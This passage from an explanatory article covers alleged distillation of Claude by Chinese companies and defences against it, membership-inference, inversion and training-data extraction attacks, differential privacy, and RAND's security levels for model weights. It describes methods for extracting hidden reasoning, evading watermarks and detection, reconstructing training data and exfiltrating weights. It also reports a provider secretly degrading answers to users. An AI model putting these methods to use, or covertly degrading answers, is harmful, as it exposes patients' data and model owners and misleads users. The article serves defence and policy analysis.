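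The main reply is that the buyers accepted conditions and then broke them. Anthropic forbids this use and does not serve customers in China, and the buyers used 20,000 false names to get access. The agencies also say that the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If so, they may not have paid for everything they used. These are good reasons to call the access dishonest but weaker reasons to call the answers stolen, because a laboratory that bought the same answers openly would learn just as much from them. Whether trade-secret law covers such answers is a separate question.

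Anthropic also argues that distillation is dangerous because the copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A distilled model can learn to refuse requests if its training data contains refusals, but the distiller decides which data to include. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own model to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was choosing its own restrictions and had no particular reason to copy Anthropic's.

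### Limits on use and detail

A rate limit caps how many queries an account can send in a given time. It can't stop the attack on the small model, which takes only three queries, and it is weak against distillation. Alibaba's alleged campaign in the spring averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day. A programmer can send more than that in a morning, so a cap low enough to stop the campaign would have made Claude useless to many honest customers. The distillers could also have offset a lower cap by using more accounts.

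Limits still help when they target unusual growth. The three agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with usage out of proportion to their price. The first check would inconvenience an honest company that moves a large product to Claude overnight, although the company could explain the sudden usage to the sales team.

Returning less detail protects models that output scores better than models that output text, because a text model's answers are themselves the training material for distillation. Companies can still hide a model's reasoning, but DeepSeek allegedly got around this by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out the reasoning that might have led there. That reasoning can be useful for training even if it doesn't match how Claude originally reached the answer. Hiding the reasoning also makes it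 harder for honest users to find mistakes in an answer.

### Detecting the distillers

Anthropic's February report includes a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete, transparent reasoning. Many honest customers write such prompts, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns.

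Anthropic has since reported that its safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data and cut the reasoning they could extract by a factor of 10 to 100. EconoTimes, which relays these early results, also reports that the automated filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, that some developers had to change their software, and that Anthropic has again charged for certain blocked requests since 24 September.

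These are good results, but a small percentage of a large total can still be a large number. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as in the whole February account. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. Similarly, a service that receives 100 million honest requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.1% of them would block 100,000 a day. Anthropic can also measure the reduction only in campaigns it has recognised, and its figures don't include distillers that have moved to another company's model.

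That last problem is why the agencies want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to share evidence. According to the agencies, the Chinese firms spread requests across several routes and switch automatically when a company blocks one. Some resellers also remove the data that would identify the customer. SecureWorld points out that competing companies have no established way to share such evidence, and that the agencies did not suggest who should organise the sharing.

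Michael Kratsios, the White House official who wrote an April memo on distillation, was more hopeful. He argued that companies that depend on distillation may not be able to sustain their models' abilities as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Losing access would slow the training of new models, but existing models would keep what they have learned.

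### Secretly worse answers

The agencies' most contentious recommendation is to alter answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A company might give shallower reasoning or vary the style to make the answers less useful for training. If it announced the change, the distiller would switch accounts. The agencies say companies should notify safety researchers and outside evaluators.

Hidden changes had already upset Anthropic's users. In June the company apologised for secretly limiting Claude Fable 5 and promised that flagged requests would instead visibly switch to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's original terms, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, applied the hidden limits to requests for help with developing advanced language models. The terms listed safeguards against distillation among those users could see, although WinBuzzer (2026) describes the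 affected requests as suspected distillation. Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but any customer who got a poor answer could now wonder whether it was deliberate.

Organised distillers may be the users most likely to notice that answers have been made worse. The agencies say the Chinese firms run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Suppose a distiller regularly sends 200 questions whose answers it knows, and Claude normally gets 180 right. If the score suddenly drops to 150, the drop is very unlikely to be chance, and the distiller can move to another account. A small business that Anthropic has misjudged probably has no such test and may go on using the worse answers. If those answers concern a patient's medicine or the safety of a bridge, it would be much better to refuse the business openly than to give it worse answers.

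As Zhou and colleagues note, a reseller's customers also cannot verify which model it runs, so they may be unable to tell the effects of a hidden safeguard from those of a cheaper model the reseller has substituted.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

Watermarks and fingerprints can help a model's owner prove that somebody copied it, but they do not prevent copying. A common text watermark uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the favoured half. A reader without the key sees nothing unusual. In 200 words of text without the watermark, about 100 will come from the favoured half. The probability of 130 or more doing so by chance is less than 1 in 50,000.

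A model trained on watermarked answers can pick up the same preference. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues could detect the preference with high confidence when they had the suspect model's weights, even if only 5% of its training text was watermarked. Several of the companies accused in the 2026 dispute publish their weights, so an American company that had watermarked its answers could run the test without the developer's help.

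Distillers can weaken the watermark before training. Wang and Luan list paraphrasing and translating text into another language and back among the methods that work, and cite a proof that one family of watermarks becomes less reliable with more edits. Rewriting millions of answers costs money and may introduce errors, but a cheap model can do much of it. The watermark also makes word choice slightly worse for honest users. Code is harder to watermark because often only one next symbol will make the program run, and coding was one of the main skills the Chinese companies allegedly wanted from Claude.

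A fingerprint is a set of questions to which a model gives unusual answers. For the hospital's logistic regression, the weights would serve as a fingerprint. Another hospital with similar patients might get weights near 0.8 and −0.5, but if 300 weights matched to three decimal places, copying would be by far the most likely explanation. The owner of a language model can train it to give odd answers to secret questions, then ask a suspect model those questions. This works well when someone has copied the weights, but a distilled model learns the odd answers only if the distiller happened to ask something close to the secret questions.

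Anthropic based its February attributions on accounts and network data, which are evidence of who sent the queries. A fingerprint or watermark in a finished Chinese model would be better evidence that its developer had trained on the answers. Resemblances that Anthropic did not plant are much less convincing. For example, a model may call itself Claude because it was trained on conversations with Claude that people posted online.

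## What a stolen model reveals about its training data

Someone who steals a model, whether by breaking into a server or by using its answers to copy it, may also be able to recover parts of its training data. They can seldom recover the whole set, but a few types of small model can expose nearly all of it. The hospital in the invented example would therefore have to decide whether to warn its patients even if only the model was stolen.

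Comparing the file sizes of a model and its training data gives a rough idea of how much of the data the model could hold. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns from far more general text than its weights could store word for word. In fine-tuning, the developer or a customer continues the training on a much smaller set, such as a hospital's notes. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, point out that a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, while the fine-tuning set may take up less than 1 gigabyte. The weights have ample room for the smaller set. Researchers call it memorisation when the weights retain something about a particular example beyond the general pattern, and how much they retain depends mostly on the training.

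### Was this patient in the training data?

Membership inference matters most when a record's presence in the training data is itself sensitive. If a model was trained only on records of an addiction clinic's patients, anyone who shows that a neighbour's record was in the training data also reveals that the neighbour was treated there.

The attacker needs the record, or a good guess at it, and computes the model's loss on it. The loss measures how wrong the model was and is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss suggests that the record was one of them. This evidence is weak by itself, because some patients are easy to predict. Almost any readmission model will give a high risk to someone who has been readmitted five times this year, whether or not it was trained on that person's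 record.

A better attack compares the stolen model's loss on the record with the loss expected if the record had been left out of training. To do this, the attacker trains many reference models, also called shadow models, of the same type on similar data, half with the record and half without. Suppose the patient did return to hospital. The reference models trained without the record give that outcome a probability of about 60%, those trained with it give about 87%, and the stolen model gives 90%.

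The best-known version, the Likelihood Ratio Attack or LiRA, converts each probability to log odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because log odds roughly follow a bell curve within each group. In the example, the two curves centre on 0.4 and 1.9, and the stolen model's value is 2.2. If both curves have a standard deviation of 0.6, that value is almost 80 times as likely under the "with" curve as under the "without" curve. The attacker concludes that the patient's record was in the training data if this ratio passes a threshold, set high enough to keep false alarms rare.

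In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) ran LiRA with 256 reference models per experiment. They assumed an attacker who could query the target model and see its exact probabilities but had no access to its weights. They trained one target in three ways to sort small photographs into ten classes.

| How they trained the model | Members found, at 0.1% false alarms | Accuracy on new photographs |
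| --- | --- | --- |
| As in earlier research on LiRA | 10.3% | 93.6% |
| With more precautions against overfitting | 2.7% | 94.1% |
| The same, starting from a pretrained model | 0.5% | 97.0% |

The first model was overfitted, meaning it matched its training photographs much more closely than new ones. Its loss was 71 times as high on new photographs. The precautions were ordinary, such as rotating and recolouring the photographs at random during training, and they also made this model slightly more accurate. The other experiment of interest to a hospital used a table of purchases by 197,324 shoppers. Similar precautions cut the share of training-set members found from 4.5% to 0.8%, but accuracy on new shoppers fell from 94.9% to 93.2%.

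### The base rate

Finding 10% of members with 0.1% false alarms sounds like a reliable attack. How far anyone should trust its positive answers depends on how many of the candidates were members to begin with. If π is that share, *T* the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack finds) and *F* the false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags), then the precision, or share of positive answers that are right, is

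π*T* / (π*T* + (1 − π)*F*).

Researchers usually test on a half-and-half mixture. With π = 0.5, *T* = 0.1 and *F* = 0.001, the precision is 0.05 / 0.0505, or 99%.

Now suppose that one candidate in a thousand is a member, which might be realistic for an addiction clinic in a large city. A million candidates then include 1,000 members, and the attack finds 100 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,000 others, which is 999 people. Only 100 of the 1,099 people it flags are members, so the precision has dropped to about 9%, although the attack has not changed.

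A list that is 91% wrong would be very weak evidence against anyone on it. It could still be useful to a blackmailer, because each person on it is about 90 times as likely as a random resident to have been a patient. The people wrongly flagged could also suffer, like the voters whose Deep Root scores were wrong.

The false-alarm rate is also hard to control. An attacker without the training data has to set the threshold using the reference models, and the target may behave differently. When Jebreel and Sánchez aimed for 0.001% false alarms on the second photograph model in the table, they got 0.033% on average. The precision was 91% if one candidate in ten was a member and 67% if one in a hundred was. A thief who had also taken the hospital's test set could measure the stolen model's false-alarm rate directly by running those records through it, because they are known not to have been used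 in training.

### Large training sets and small ones

Membership inference works poorly on text that a language model was trained on only once, among millions of other texts. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to a billion weights on web text to run LiRA properly. They report the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 128 reference models per attack, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 across six model sizes, each trained for a single pass over its text. Attacks that skip the reference models need less compute but often do barely better than guessing.

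The attack worked better when models read the same text more than once. When a model read half of the text twice instead of all of it once, the attack's AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Against another model, it reached 0.80 after ten passes. Today's leading models are far larger than any of these, and nobody outside their developers could afford 128 copies of one for comparison. Pretraining data is fairly safe from this attack, partly because the attack is so expensive.

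Hospital datasets are smaller, and developers often go through them many times during training. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 49.5 million weights on the health records of 228,508 patients. It works like a language model but predicts the next diagnosis, drug or test result instead of the next word. For one version, they added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Medical knowledge could not help the model guess this label, so any accuracy above chance had to come from memory.

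The model recovered the labels of its training patients with an AUC of 0.549, compared with 0.500 for patients it had never seen, which is a real but tiny effect. A second model, deliberately overfitted on just 1,000 patients, had an AUC of 1.000 for those patients. The test would therefore have caught heavy memorisation in the large model. Because the two models are extremes, the experiment doesn't show at what size a training set becomes safe. A low average could also mask high exposure for a few patients.

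### Model inversion and the warfarin study

In model inversion, an attacker uses a model to infer something unknown about a person. Fredrikson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014 with a study of the blood thinner warfarin. Doctors can use a model to predict the correct dose from a patient's age, other characteristics and certain genetic variants. The researchers used such a model in reverse, to infer a patient's genetic variants from the dose and the other characteristics.

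A made-up formula shows how. Suppose the weekly dose in milligrams is

40 − 10 × *g*,

where *g* is the number of copies of a variant that the patient carries (0, 1 or 2). Anyone who learns that a patient takes 20 milligrams can work out that *g* is 2. Real doses depend on other things as well, so the real attack tries every possible value and picks the most probable one, given the dose, the patient's known characteristics and how common each variant is.

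The objection is that the formula works just as well on patients who were not in the training data. If the gene affects the dose, any good model of the relationship allows the same inference, as would a table in a medical journal. The attack may therefore reveal only a general relationship that applies to any patient, in which case leaving a patient out of the training data would not have protected them.

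Researchers can separate the two by running the same attack on people whose records were not in the training data. Stibbe and colleagues did this for depression, using 300 patients with the diagnosis from the training data and 300 from outside it. They gave the model a short opening from each record that did not mention depression and had it continue each record 20 times. Depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others, so being in the training data made no detectable difference. However, the openings were only just long enough to be unique, and longer ones might have revealed more.

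*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested longer prompts on another model trained on the same hospital database. The model flagged nobody as having a mental health condition when the prompt contained only facts such as age and sex. With the first 50 entries of each record, it flagged 202 patients, 72% of them correctly, although only 6% of all patients had such a diagnosis.

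Some of this success comes from general medical knowledge. The model predicted HIV for one patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, but a doctor might have suspected the same. The researchers worried more about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations. But heavy drinkers fall more often, so even this prediction could reflect a general pattern rather than memorized data about one patient.

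Inversion can also produce a typical input for a class. For most models the result is a harmless average, but if a face-recognition model has one class per person, the result is a picture of someone whose photographs were in the training set.

### Getting the text back

Training-data extraction is the most direct of these attacks, because the model writes out the passages or records it learned from. The standard test prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checks whether it continues with the other 50.

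*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) calculates the probability of an exact 50-token continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Even if every token had a probability of 90%, the result would be only 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. The paper counts a passage as memorised if the probability is at least 0.1%. At that threshold, a person would need about 1,000 attempts on average to get the exact continuation.

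In a test of 14 models on 200 books, most of the models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter novel, it produced nearly the whole book. An attacker can sometimes extract a book without having the model's weights. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting books from production language models* that two commercial models reproduced about 77% and 70% of the same Harry Potter novel when simply asked to continue it.

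Famous books are probably memorised most because so many copies and quotations of them are online. Deleting exact duplicates from the training data only partly helps. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) reports that a slightly altered copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one. This is a problem for hospitals, where doctors often copy yesterday's note and change a line or two, so a patient with a long stay may have dozens of near-identical notes.

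Tests that check only for exact matches also miss some leaks, because a near-copy of a patient's record can still expose private information. In one example from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the model had no chance of reproducing a passage exactly but an 86% chance of producing it with at most five small edits.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned language models with 8 billion weights to suggest diagnoses, using the records of 10,000 inpatients at Yale New Haven Health. They then prompted the models with the beginnings of those records. Across 10,000 responses, one model reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. In a sample of 200 responses that overlapped substantially with the records, the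 researchers also found 98 sensitive details of other kinds, such as a history of drug use.

These numbers come from records in which the researchers deliberately left the identifiers, whereas a hospital would normally try to remove them first. A date by itself identifies nobody, and some of the names were probably doctors'. The attacker also needs the beginning of the record, and a longer beginning works better. Given 50 tokens, the model reproduced a run of 30 tokens from the record in 2.3% of cases, and given 500 tokens it did so in 28%. Before fine-tuning, the same model did so in 0% and 7% of cases. The 7% is presumably due to stock phrases, which are common in medical notes, so only the increase after fine-tuning is evidence of memorisation.

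Li and colleagues also followed one model through ten passes over the data. Its diagnoses were most accurate after the seventh pass, when it reproduced 30-token runs in 7.5% of cases. By the tenth pass it was less accurate and the share had risen to 11.6%. If the invented hospital's training went the same way, the last three of its ten checkpoints would leak more and predict less accurately than the one it uses, so the hospital has good reason to delete them.

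### What the weights add

Many of the experiments on "query access" give the attacker more than a real customer gets. LiRA needs the exact probability of the correct answer, but a hospital's service might return only "high" or "low". A thief with the weights can calculate exact probabilities for any number of records, with no filter on the outputs and no log of the attempts. The thief can also run a passage of text through the model once to get the probability that Cooper and colleagues used. A customer who sees only text might need thousands of samples to estimate it. *Stolen Memories* (2019) listed a security breach among the ways an attacker might get access to a model's weights.

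Researchers disagree about whether the weights help with membership inference beyond that. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) argues mathematically that, under certain assumptions, the best possible attack needs only the loss. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) showed that this argument fails for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, and that the best possible attack does use the weights. Jebreel and Sánchez describe the gains so far as marginal, while *LeakBoost* (2026) describes the signals from access to the weights as typically stronger. An owner should probably assume that a thief can do somewhat, but not enormously, better than a customer who sees exact scores.

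For some small models the difference is much larger. A random forest makes predictions by combining many decision trees, and common software stores in each tree the number of training records of each class that reached each point. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (2024) describes how to search for the training set that best fits all these counts at once. A forest of two tiny trees, trained on three patients, is enough to show why this can work:

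| Tree | Group | Came back | Did not come back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Diabetic | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | Not diabetic | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Over 65 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 65 or under | 1 | 0 |

The first tree shows that the one patient who did not come back is non-diabetic, and the second shows that this patient is over 65. The other two are both diabetic, and only one of them is over 65. These three records are the entire training set. Someone who could only ask for predictions would not see the counts. A real forest has far more records and inputs, but it also has many more trees, each of which adds constraints. If the model can make its predictions without the counts, a hospital could at least delete them before sending it to a provider.

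A thief can also compare a fine-tuned model with the public model it started from. Morris and colleagues searched public web text for examples that would push the original weights towards the fine-tuned ones. In one test, the hidden fine-tuning data was news articles in four categories. A new model trained on the text they selected was 80% accurate, compared with 65% for randomly chosen text and 88% for the real data. Because the method only finds a substitute for the data, it threatens the owner's investment more than anyone's privacy. *WARP* (2026) describes a way to estimate the mix of subjects in the fine-tuning data from the two sets of weights. A competitor could use this to learn that a company has been training heavily on tax law, much as it could from Mercor's task lists.

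### Domingo-Ferrer's doubts

Josep Domingo-Ferrer, a computer scientist at Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Catalonia, thinks that the field exaggerates all of this. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that regulators treat the release of a model almost like the release of its training data, and that this pushes European developers into defences that make their models worse. (The law on whether a model counts as personal data is a separate matter.)

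His main argument concerns an attacker, Alice, who wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in the training data. Alice knows a few facts about Neil, such as his age and job, and finds that a matching record was in the data. Unless the data covers the whole population, the record may belong to somebody else with the same age and job, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data does cover everyone, Alice has learned nothing, because she already knew that Neil was in it. She also can't tell which income is his if the matching records show different incomes.

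He considers rebuilding whole records by guessing and testing even less promising. The attacker would have to run a membership test on every possible combination of values. The American system of diagnosis codes has roughly 70,000 entries, so five codes allow about 10<sup>24</sup> combinations. An attacker could try the most likely combinations first, but those are the least revealing. When a model produces something that looks like a training record, the attacker has no original to check it against.

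Much of the evidence supports him. The results on pretraining data are close to random, and he cites an earlier study with the same finding. Hayes and colleagues also found that an attacker who can identify a training text may still be unable to extract it. Of the 1,000 texts that their attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were, but the researchers could not extract any of them in a realistic number of attempts. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

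Domingo-Ferrer's standard of proof is too strict, though. He asks whether an inference is "unequivocal", but a blackmailer or an insurer may need only a probable one. As he acknowledges, the dilemma about Neil also has a gap, because membership reveals the disease if everyone in the training data has it. The addiction clinic's data would be such a case. It does not cover the whole city, so membership would tell an attacker something new, and an attacker with Neil's detailed medical history is unlikely to confuse him with anyone else.

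The computation required is a weaker obstacle than he suggests, at least for small models. A companion review, *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026), classifies any attack that needs two or more extra models as high-cost. That is sensible for a large neural network, but a logistic regression like the one in the readmission example takes seconds to train, so a laptop could train 256 reference models in about an hour. The review also covers only attacks made without the model's weights, which is reasonable for a model behind a website but not for a stolen one, because the thief has the weights.

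Averages also make his conclusion look stronger. He objects that an earlier study, which planted random sequences in the training data, was too pessimistic about privacy, because such sequences are probably outliers whose membership is easy to discover. But some patients are outliers too. Someone with two rare diseases and an unusual operation has a record unlike any other, and an attack that fails on everybody else may still work on that patient. He also accepts that fine-tuned language models are much more vulnerable than pretrained ones. The data that customers sent to Fireworks for training was fine-tuning data.

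### Differential privacy

Precautions against overfitting reduce leakage on average but don't guarantee a limit on leakage for any particular patient. Differential privacy provides such a guarantee by requiring training to be random and limiting how much one record can change the probabilities of training's possible outcomes.

Let *M* be the training procedure, and let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that are identical except that *D* contains one more record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set *S* of possible models,

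P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ.

A small ε means the two probabilities must be nearly equal. The δ allows for rare failures and should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a procedure could satisfy the definition while occasionally publishing someone's full record.

A limit on membership inference follows in two steps. Take any attack at all, and let *S* be the set of models for which it answers "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of that answer is P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*), which is the attack's true-positive rate. If the record was left out, the probability is P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*), which is the false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

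true-positive rate ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × false-positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack can find at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, of members. Even if half of the candidates are members, its precision can't exceed about 73%. If one in a thousand candidates is a member, its precision can't exceed about 0.27%.

Jebreel and Sánchez reached 0.5% with ordinary precautions and a pretrained model, which is close to 0.27%. But their figure is an average for one attack, and it could be higher for a better attack or an unusual photograph. The differential-privacy limit holds for each record separately and for every attack, including attacks that use the weights and attacks not yet invented. It assumes that the thief has not also stolen the random numbers from the training run, so a hospital should not leave them in a log.

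The limit weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, e<sup>ε</sup> is about 2,981, so for an attack with 0.1% false alarms, the limit on the share of members found is 298%, which rules nothing out. The guarantee then means little, but such training may still help, because real attacks generally fall well short of what the formula allows.

The protection also depends on what counts as a record. The invented hospital's table has one row per stay. If the guarantee covers one row, a patient with five stays effectively has an ε of 5, and the limit at 0.1% false alarms rises from 0.27% to about 15%. To protect frequent patients equally, the hospital would have to treat all of a patient's rows as one record.

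### What it costs in accuracy

At each step of training a neural network this way, the program works out how each record would change the weights, caps the size of that change and adds random noise to the sum of the capped changes. The noise hides what any single patient's record contributed, but it also makes what the model learns less precise.

Adding noise reduces accuracy most for small groups of patients. Suppose the hospital publishes the share of patients who were readmitted, with enough noise for ε = 1. The typical error is about one divided by the number of patients. For 30,000 patients that is 0.003 percentage points, which is negligible. For ten patients with a rare disease it is 10 percentage points, which makes the figure nearly useless. Models behave similarly, so a general readmission score could stay accurate overall while its predictions get much worse for patients with rare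 diseases, who also most need the privacy protection.

Domingo-Ferrer writes that meaningful differential privacy can cause "two-digit drops" in accuracy, though he does not measure this himself. That is about right for models trained from scratch. In 2022, De and colleagues at DeepMind reached 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8 on the same photographs that Jebreel and Sánchez used, around 13 percentage points below Jebreel and Sánchez's ordinary models. When De and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model pretrained on other images, they came within about 4 points of the best ordinary result on a harder task. Differential privacy did not cover the pretraining images, so this approach suits a hospital that can start from a public model and has only its own patients to protect.

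Differential privacy also makes language models perform much worse. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights trained from the start with differential privacy at an ε of about 2. By Google's comparison, it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

Small medical models can do even worse. In *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild the training data of random forests trained with differential privacy. The noise that differential privacy adds made this harder, but the only forests that resisted completely predicted no better than giving everyone the same answer. This is consistent with the privacy guarantee, which limits the effect of any one record but does not stop an attacker from reconstructing whatever follows from the general pattern.

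Fredrikson and colleagues had the same difficulty with a warfarin dosing model. Differential privacy stopped their inversion attack if they added enough noise, but the attack relied on the link between genes and dose, which the model was supposed to learn. In simulated clinical trials, using models with that much noise to set doses exposed patients to a higher risk of strokes, bleeding and death.

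## Protecting model weights: RAND's five security levels

Differential privacy limits what a stolen model reveals about its training data, but the thief still has a working model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) examined how to prevent the theft of the most advanced, or frontier, language models. Companies had promised to match their security to the risks of their models, and RAND wanted them and policymakers to mean the same thing by "secure".

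RAND concentrated on weights partly because a thief who has them needs little more than computers to run them. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design, which an engineer can memorize, or its training data, much of which developers collect from public sources. RAND assumed that the models take up terabytes and that customers need them online. The invented hospital also needs its readmission model online, but that model is far smaller.

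### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories.

| Category | Routes | An example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that the owner has not updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Using an exposed key, as at Fireworks |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the login software |
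| Bypassing the security system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a cable |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in a data centre |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with a package, as with LiteLLM |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

RAND included an attack route if it found a real attack on a digital system that had used it. If it found none, it still included routes that most of the experts who commented thought likely to become practical, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret.

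A company can't make up for weakness in one category with strength in another. Strong passwords don't stop an engineer from taking a bribe, and they don't protect a forgotten checkpoint on an old server. The hospital's nine unused checkpoints would be a liability of this second kind.

### Five kinds of attacker

RAND ranked attackers by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. The table gives the upper end of each range. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reuses these upper limits.

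| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | State agencies on a standard operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
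| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

Insiders are in the SL3 row, despite having much less money than a syndicate, because they already have access. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, so a company could face one without being a state's top priority.

### What each level requires

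Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL1 covers measures any well-run office should have, such as multi-factor authentication, regular software updates and a log of who opens sensitive files. Nhando reports that PowerSchool had not made multi-factor authentication compulsory for all accounts. If so, the company would not have met SL1.

At SL2, a company keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, and encrypts them whenever it moves them. Staff use physical security keys to log in for sensitive work, and outside specialists test the company's security by trying to break in. This level does not address insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks.

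At SL3, the company assumes that an attacker already has some access. Even authorised staff can't open the weights file and can use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. Making a full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make one. The company gives hired attackers an employee's credentials to test how far they can get. It maintains two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely.

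SL3 also bars third-party services from holding the weights. A hospital that uploads its model to an inference provider therefore can't reach SL3, however well it protects its own computers, and neither could the customers who kept models at Fireworks. Running the model in-house would satisfy the rule but might make theft easier, since a small hospital may protect its server less well than a specialist provider would.

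At SL4, the company assumes that ordinary software and general-purpose hardware can't be trusted wherever a failure could expose the weights. It keeps the weights on physically separate machines, bans phones nearby, and uses hardware to cap how fast data can leave. It holds any change to the code that handles the weights for at least 24 hours, so that an intruder with stolen accounts can't approve it overnight. It also runs a test program inside the protected area that repeatedly tries to copy itself out to the internet. RAND expects four independent layers of security and a security team of about 100.

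SL5 requires eight layers of security, armed guards, and a rule that nobody works with the system alone. Weights that customers are not using stay on a network with no outside connection. For weights that customers are using, RAND proposes a sealed device that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot release its weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and considered SL5 unachievable. It thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop, probably with help from national security agencies.

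### The evidence behind the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, although the report's conclusion says 31. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the wider security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. The company staff knew the systems best, but their employers would have to pay for whatever the report recommended.

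The experts rated how feasible each route was for each kind of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the target was an average technology company with SL1 protection. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. RAND then chose a score near the centre of their opinions rather than calculating a strict average. It assigned defences against each route to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1. For instance, if bribery scored 1 for the two weakest kinds of attacker and 3 for a syndicate, defences against bribery would start at SL3.

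The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about defending against the most capable attackers. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few tens of people. Government specialists told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on known cases are probably too low.

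SL3 is an informed prediction about which defences would stop a syndicate, because RAND did not test the levels by comparing companies that had reached them with those that had not. The lists are most useful for finding gaps, and RAND warns against treating them as a complete standard.

### Egress limits by arithmetic

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network, so the largest models would take the longest to steal. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each takes up 2 terabytes.

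At 10 megabytes a second, a thief needs about 2.3 days to copy 2 terabytes of model weights. At 100 kilobytes a second, the copy takes about 231 days, which gives the owner much more time to notice.

The Mercor breach shows how much a limit on outbound data could matter. The intruder had access for about six days, so taking the 4,150 gigabytes that the gang advertised would have required an average speed of 8 megabytes a second. With a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, the gang could have taken only about 52 gigabytes. But Mercor handled video interviews all day, and its business couldn't have run on such a slow connection.

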